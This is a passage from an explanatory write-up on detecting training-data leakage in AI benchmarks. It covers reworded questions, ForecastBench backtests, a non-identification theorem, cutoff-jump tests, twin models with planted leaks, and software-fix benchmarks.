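In an invented example, a model has trained on half of the older mathematics papers. Training on a paper raises its score by 20 points on questions copied from that paper, but by only 2 points on reworded questions. The gap between scores before and after the cutoff is then 10 points for the copied questions and 1 point for the reworded ones, although both sets have the same subjects, dates and papers. Reweighting by subject would not change either gap. The model is equally contaminated in both cases, but the reworded questions are a less sensitive test for contamination.

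If a benchmark mixes copied and reworded questions, the evaluator should stratify by wording as well as by subject. This requires questions of both kinds from both before and after the cutoff. If every question is reworded, reweighting cannot recover the missing contamination signal.

A better design gives the model both versions of every task and compares the drops:

wording effect = (older original − older reworded) − (newer original − newer reworded)

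This cancels any difference in difficulty between old and new tasks, as long as rewriting changes the difficulty of both by the same amount. For Xue and colleagues' problems, it gives about 14 points for Claude and 2 for Gemini. It detects only recall that rewording disrupts, so it would miss most of GPT-4o mini's recall of news events.

The comparison may also detect leakage better in some SWE-bench Multimodal repositories than in others. The benchmark's tasks use the original bug reports, so rewording cannot have hidden leakage. But the reweighting moved more than half the weight to openlayers, where fixes are longer than in some other repositories and so probably harder to recall. The reweighting made the tasks from before and after the cutoff more alike, but if openlayers fixes are harder to recall, it also made the comparison less able to detect leaked fixes.

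## ForecastBench: gaps where no answer could have leaked

Rewording can remove a gap even when a model has seen the source. The opposite error, a gap without leakage, is harder to show because in most comparisons some of the older tasks might have leaked. Forecasting questions allow a cleaner test. An evaluator can use only questions about events that happened after a model's training ended, split them into an earlier and a later half, and compare the model's scores on each. Any gap must then have a cause other than leakage. Zhang and Stadie ran this test on five leading models in the same paper as their LiveCodeBench analysis, and four showed a significant gap.

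### Forecasting events that have already happened

Ideally, an evaluator would ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, so researchers often use backtesting instead, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains. In a backtest, researchers pick a past date, ask the model to forecast what happened after it, and score the answers immediately. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for example, each yes-or-no question has a past forecast date, and the agent may use only information published before that date.

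An evaluator can restrict what an agent looks up, but not what the model learned in training. Suppose a model has to forecast, as of June 2025, whether a bill will pass by September. If its training data runs to December, it may have read the result. Leakage in a backtest therefore means any information from after the forecast date, including news that only hints at the outcome, and it can occur even if the benchmark question itself is not in the training data.

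*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore what they knew with models that lacked the knowledge, and found that the instruction was a poor substitute for not knowing.

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability P and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1.

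Zhang and Stadie took their questions from ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ForecastBench* as a regularly updated test of forecasts about the real future. Its live forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes, because nobody knows the answers when models submit them. Zhang and Stadie used the archive of past questions for backtesting. They selected 1,646 yes-or-no questions from four forecasting sites, with outcomes between July 2024 and July 2026. For each question, the archive also holds the crowd's forecast C from before the outcome. They scored models by their improvement over the crowd:

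score = (C − Y)² − (P − Y)²

If the crowd's forecast was 60%, the model's was 80% and the event happened, the model scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. If the event did not happen, it scores 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Subtracting the crowd's error partly adjusts for differences in difficulty between questions, since a surprising outcome increases both errors. But the model's score can also fall because the crowd got better.

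### Four false alarms

The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3, with cutoffs from September 2024 to January 2026. For each model, Zhang and Stadie kept only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after its cutoff, which left between 332 and 767 questions per model. They split these at the middle date and subtracted the later group's average from the earlier group's.

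Four models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap. MiniMax-M3's gap of 0.017 was not significant. An evaluator who saw the four gaps without knowing the cutoffs would probably have suspected leakage.

A model's training data may extend past its stated cutoff, so some outcomes could still have leaked. Paleka and colleagues found a possible example in GPT-4o. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated one, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They acknowledge that the date could have been a guess, because in October the press was already discussing a visit. They recommend a buffer of a few months, longer than Zhang and Stadie's 30 days.

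Zhang and Stadie checked this by giving all five models the same questions, from March to July 2026. On these questions, the gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.017, and none was significant. They argue that if one model's training data had run well past its stated cutoff, its gap should have stayed larger than the others. The check is less convincing for GPT-5.5 because its own test began at the end of December 2025, and the common period left out the first two months of that test, when late training data would have helped most.

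### Recency, or different questions?

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to the recency effect. If a model's training data runs up to December, it includes who is in office, which bills are pending and how the teams are playing. That information is more useful for forecasting January's events than June's. The model's score therefore falls as the events get further from its cutoff, even though the training data contains none of the answers.

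In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) found a similar decline when they tested older models on 31,510 questions generated from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and by about 19% a year afterwards. Most models declined even when they received the article containing the answer, which not knowing the outcomes cannot explain. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge of the world and its language had become outdated, but the questions may also have become harder.

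The ForecastBench questions did change. In a later experiment with the same collection, about 17% of the questions that resolved before April 2026 had the answer "yes", compared with 35.5% of those that resolved afterwards. Zhang and Stadie had screened the earlier questions, but this removed too few to explain the difference. A model that tends to answer "no" would have done worse on the later questions even if its knowledge had stayed up to date.

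The way backtests select questions may have contributed. Paleka and colleagues point out that a collection of resolved questions includes some that resolved early. If a question asks whether something will happen by December 2026, it can usually resolve by July only if the answer is "yes". Similar questions that will resolve "no" are still open in July, so they are missing from the collection.

It is therefore unclear how much of the four gaps comes from recency. The warning for evaluators holds either way, because neither cause involves a leaked answer.

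Reweighting by topic would not remove a recency effect, in which the model does worse on later questions because its knowledge is further out of date. Suppose half the questions in each period concern politics and half concern sport. On politics, the model beats the crowd by 0.05 in the earlier period and 0.01 in the later one. On sport, it beats the crowd by 0.03 in the earlier period and trails by 0.01 in the later one. The gap between periods is 0.04 for each topic, so it stays 0.04 under any topic weights applied to both periods.

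### Why scores alone cannot measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie prove a more general result, known as a non-identification theorem: even unlimited scores from one model are compatible with many different amounts of leakage. Let g be the time from the model's cutoff to a question's outcome, negative if the outcome came first, and let x be a measure of difficulty such as the crowd's forecast. Then:

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

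The model's observed average loss, such as its Brier score, is m. The honest loss, m₀, is the average loss it would have had using only legitimate information, and L is the reduction due to leakage. The theorem assumes that leakage never increases the average loss before the cutoff and has no effect on it afterward. The honest loss may change over time in any way, whether from recency or harder questions.

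After the cutoff, L is zero, so the evaluator observes the honest loss directly. Before it, the evaluator observes only the difference between two unknown numbers. Average leakage over the pre-cutoff questions, B, can be anything in this range:

0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | G < 0]

The right-hand side is the average of 1 − m over questions from before the cutoff. It is the upper limit because no loss can exceed 1.

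For example, suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. All of these explanations fit:

| Honest loss before the cutoff | Leakage | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | The model was better at forecasting the older events |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Its honest performance did not change |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | The older events were harder, which hid half the leakage |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | Without leakage, it would have been certain and wrong every time |

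The proof works the same way. For any t from 0 to 1, we can set the honest loss before the cutoff to m + t(1 − m) without changing the observed scores. Leakage is then t(1 − m), which takes every value from 0 to 1 − m as t varies. Adding questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but wouldn't rule out any row of the table.

The last row is implausible for a real model, and an evaluator could reasonably exclude it. For instance, if we assume that without leaked answers the model would do no worse than always answering 50%, leakage is at most 0.10. But that limit comes from the assumption, which can't be tested with the scores.

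The same reasoning applies when older scores are no better than newer ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without any search results. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.211 on events up to the end of 2024 and a better score of 0.183 on events from 30 June 2025. Of the four Claude models they tested, only Opus 4.1 has a listed cutoff (March 2025) before the later period.

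Opus improved by 0.028 on the later questions, even though it could have read about many of the older outcomes. That doesn't rule out leakage, because the later questions were probably easier. Two Qwen2.5 models with an October 2023 cutoff also improved, by 0.021 and 0.030, and Li and colleagues say that both periods fall after that cutoff. Easier questions could have hidden leakage of about 0.02 or 0.03 in Opus's scores. Opus improved about as much as the Qwen models, so comparing it with them gives no sign of leakage. But they are weak controls, because neither forecast significantly better than someone who always gave the overall share of "yes" outcomes.

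### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To estimate leakage, an evaluator needs information from outside the scores, such as a control model, as in the LiveCodeBench analysis, or the date of the cutoff. Events from the week before and the week after a cutoff should be about equally hard to forecast, and the model's general knowledge should be about equally fresh for both, but only the earlier events can have leaked. A sudden change in the score at the cutoff is therefore a sign of leakage. Economists call this kind of comparison regression discontinuity.

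In symbols, the jump is the loss just after the cutoff minus the loss just before it:

J(x) = m(x, 0⁺) − m(x, 0⁻) = L(x, 0⁻)

The second equality requires the honest loss to be continuous at the cutoff, so it may change gradually but can't jump.

Suppose a model's loss without leakage would rise steadily from 0.18 three months before the cutoff to 0.22 three months after it, and leakage lowers the loss on every earlier question by 0.05. The average observed loss is 0.14 in the three months before the cutoff and 0.21 in the three months after, a gap of 0.07. At the cutoff, the observed loss jumps from 0.15 to 0.20, which matches the true leakage effect of 0.05. Comparing shorter periods on either side of the cutoff reduces the error from the gradual rise but leaves fewer questions.

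A new source of questions that starts on the cutoff date would violate continuity. An election shortly after the cutoff might too, if it suddenly changed which events people asked about.

Two other problems tend to hide leakage. First, as with the facts in AntiLeakBench, training data may contain little about outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff. Second, some outcomes are almost certain in advance, such as an election where one candidate has a huge lead in the polls. A model can forecast these just after its cutoff almost as well as if it had read the result, so the jump shrinks. Even a good estimate covers only leakage near the cutoff, and outcomes from a year earlier may have leaked much more.

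### Planting leaks in twin models

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text, mixed with news-style documents about ForecastBench questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes. For the other copy, they removed the outcomes but kept the source, topic and length the same, so that it also gained recent knowledge but not the answers.

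The experiment used 988 questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026, leaving out those the original model already answered confidently and correctly. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. They measured leakage as the difference between the twins' Brier scores.

With no documents, the difference was −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the copy with answers had not become a better forecaster in general. The difference rose to about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with sixteen, and 0.063 with sixty-four.

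Leakage also helped most on the questions that the twin without answers got most wrong. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Zhang and Stadie had predicted such a pattern from a simple model, in which a leak moves the forecast part of the way, w, from its honest value to the outcome:

leakage on a question = honest loss × w(2 − w)

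If a model's forecast without a leak was 40% and the event happened, its Brier loss is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 100%, which is 70%, cuts the loss to 0.09. That is a three-quarters reduction, so a vague memory can improve a Brier score substantially. If the forecast without a leak was already 90%, even perfect recall would reduce the loss by only 0.01. The formula fitted the twins reasonably well but overstated the effect on the hardest questions.

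The twins also served as a test of the search for a jump. Within 90 days of the artificial cutoff, the copy with answers showed a jump of 0.052, and the copy without them showed a jump of 0.012, which was not significant. At a placebo date 120 days earlier, the jump for the copy with answers was −0.014. The method detected the planted leakage at the right date, and recent knowledge alone did not produce a significant jump.

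But the jump was about twice the true average leakage of 0.024 per question. Much of the excess seems to come from spillover, the effect of leaked documents on questions they do not mention. The planted outcomes were 83% "no", and the model learned to lean that way, lowering its probability of "yes" by nearly ten percentage points even on questions without documents. That lean did little harm before the cutoff, when most outcomes were "no", but it added 0.028 to the Brier score afterwards, when "yes" was more common. In the comparison, this added error was mistaken for a benefit of leakage before the cutoff.

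Zhang and Stadie therefore describe a jump as the total footprint of contamination at the cutoff. Spillover could also shrink a jump if leaked documents improved forecasts of later events. Outcomes in ordinary training data are more varied and more thinly spread, so the lean is probably weaker there than in the twins.

The experiment used a short additional round of training on one model. To get evidence from full training, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with known numbers of copies of benchmark questions and answers. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies raised it by about 40. These results confirm that more copies inflate accuracy more, but Hubble cannot be used to test the jump method because the questions have no dates.

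### Five models and a matched control

Zhang and Stadie next looked for leakage in models whose training data they could not control. They compared scores on 265 questions from before July 2025 with scores on 1,207 later ones, and subtracted the change in a control model's scores. Before seeing any adjusted results, they chose GPT-5 as the control because its forecasting record on later questions most resembled that of Qwen3.5, their main target. GPT-5's September 2024 cutoff comes before all the questions.

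| Model | Raw gap | Gap minus GPT-5's gap | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.060 | +0.020 | −0.063 to +0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | −0.058 to +0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 | −0.039 to +0.026 | 0.046 |

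All five raw gaps are positive, though only MiniMax-M3's is significant. After the adjustment, none is significantly positive. Zhang and Stadie then replaced GPT-5 as the control with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Qwen3.5's adjusted gap rose from 0.020 to 0.055. A weak control barely benefits from recent knowledge, so subtracting its change leaves most of the recency effect in the estimate, which makes the larger figure misleading. Chance could also explain the difference between the two controls, since the larger figure's interval runs from −0.028 to +0.151.

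These results are weak evidence that the models are free of leakage. In the twin experiment, sixteen documents per question produced an effect of about 0.04, which is smaller than every minimum detectable effect in the table. The dividing date of July 2025 also weakens the evidence. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, and MiniMax-M3's cutoff is January 2026, so both models could have learned outcomes from before and after the dividing date. Leakage that inflated scores equally in both periods would cancel out of the comparison.

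GPT-5 may also be a poor match for Qwen3.5. On questions from after late February 2026, which neither model could have seen, Qwen3.5's advantage over GPT-5 shrank by about 0.015 a month. The average dates of the two groups in the main comparison are 9.5 months apart, so a decline at that rate would create a gap of 0.14 without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie argue that such a decline would inflate the estimate, which makes the lack of a positive result more reassuring, but they do not apply the rate to the earlier period. The possible error of 0.14 is seven times as large as the estimate, so the estimate's exact value is hard to trust.

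A second test, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, showed no significant jump at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Its minimum detectable effects ranged from 0.053 to 0.111, so it too could have missed leakage as large as that from sixteen documents.

### The jump for GPT-5.5

Zhang and Stadie found one jump using a better control. ForecastBench stores forecasts that models submitted before the events happened, so these forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with the stored forecasts of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) on questions from the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than on questions from the 90 days after it.

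Only 60 questions come from before the cutoff, and 339 come from after it. Zhang and Stadie calculated the interval by resampling groups of questions, each from a single site and month. The three months and four sites before the cutoff give at most twelve groups, and intervals based on so few groups are often too narrow.

Moving the dividing date is another useful check. If leakage stops on 1 December, a later date puts clean questions in the older group, which should shrink the jump by a predictable amount.

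| Dividing date | Measured jump | Expected from a 1 December cutoff | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days earlier | −0.017 | +0.042 | 18 and 101 |
| 30 days earlier | +0.052 | +0.070 | 35 and 314 |
| 1 December 2025 | +0.078 | | 60 and 339 |
| 30 days later | +0.037 | +0.036 | 101 and 380 |
| 60 days later | +0.005 | +0.007 | 314 and 319 |

The two later dates fit almost exactly. The earliest does not, but it has only 18 older questions. The table also shows that a cutoff date 30 days too late would have halved the estimate, which matters because developers usually give cutoffs only to the month.

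Testing placebo dates, where no cutoff falls, gives a rough idea of how large a false jump can be. GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump of 0.030 at one such date, 1 April 2026, and the largest false jump in any placebo test was 0.048. The jump at GPT-5.5's actual cutoff is clearly larger, so some leakage is the most likely explanation, but the amount is uncertain.

With MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 and not significant. Zhang and Stadie note that both controls have January 2026 cutoffs and may have learned the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, in which case subtracting their scores would remove some of the leakage. This explanation is plausible, but the finding then depends on a single comparison.

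The stored forecasts also give reason to doubt that recency was the main cause of GPT-5.5's false alarm in the opening test. After December 2025, its advantage over the older models shrank by only 0.0015 a month (the interval runs from a fall of 0.0062 to a rise of 0.0031). Even at the fastest rate of decline in that interval, the advantage would have shrunk by about 0.02 over the roughly three and a half months between the two halves of the opening test, a third of the 0.061 gap. Most of the decline therefore seems to have affected the older models too, which would happen if the later questions were harder to forecast or the crowd had improved.

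### From forecasts to software fixes

The theorem also applies to software benchmarks. If a failed task counts as a loss of 1 and a solved task as 0, then 1 − m is the resolve rate, so leakage can be anywhere from zero to the pre-cutoff resolve rate. For SWE-agent M on SWE-bench Multimodal, that range is 0 to 11 points, the same limit as before.

Partial recall works differently, however. Zhang and Stadie suggest treating w as the chance that a model reproduces a memorized fix, and assuming that otherwise it attempts the task honestly with a chance of success p₀:

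chance of success = p₀ + w(1 − p₀)

If w is 0.5, leakage raises a success rate of 20% to 60%, but a rate of 80% only to 90%. As in forecasting, leakage helps most on tasks the model would otherwise fail. But halving w halves the gain, so faint memories inflate resolve rates less than they inflate Brier scores.

Recent information probably also matters less for repairing code than for forecasting. Adding two missing lines to Django's login code does not require last month's news. But a model may be most accurate about a library's functions and file layout as they stood shortly before its cutoff. As the library changes, the model could become worse at repairing it, even if its training data contained no fixes. Reweighting by repository would not correct for this.

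An evaluator can look for such an effect by splitting the post-cutoff tasks into earlier and later halves, as Zhang and Stadie did with forecasts. SWE-rebench allows a rough version of this test for GPT-4.1, whose score fell between two post-cutoff sets of tasks, but chance could explain the fall. For GPT-4o on SWE-bench Multimodal, each half would have only eight or nine tasks.

Looking for a jump in scores at the cutoff requires even more tasks, because it uses only those dated close to the cutoff. It also requires accurate dates, and a software fix is harder to date than an election result. If the evaluator dates fixes by when the maintainers accepted them, some that the model saw in training as proposals will be counted as post-cutoff, and the measured jump will shrink.
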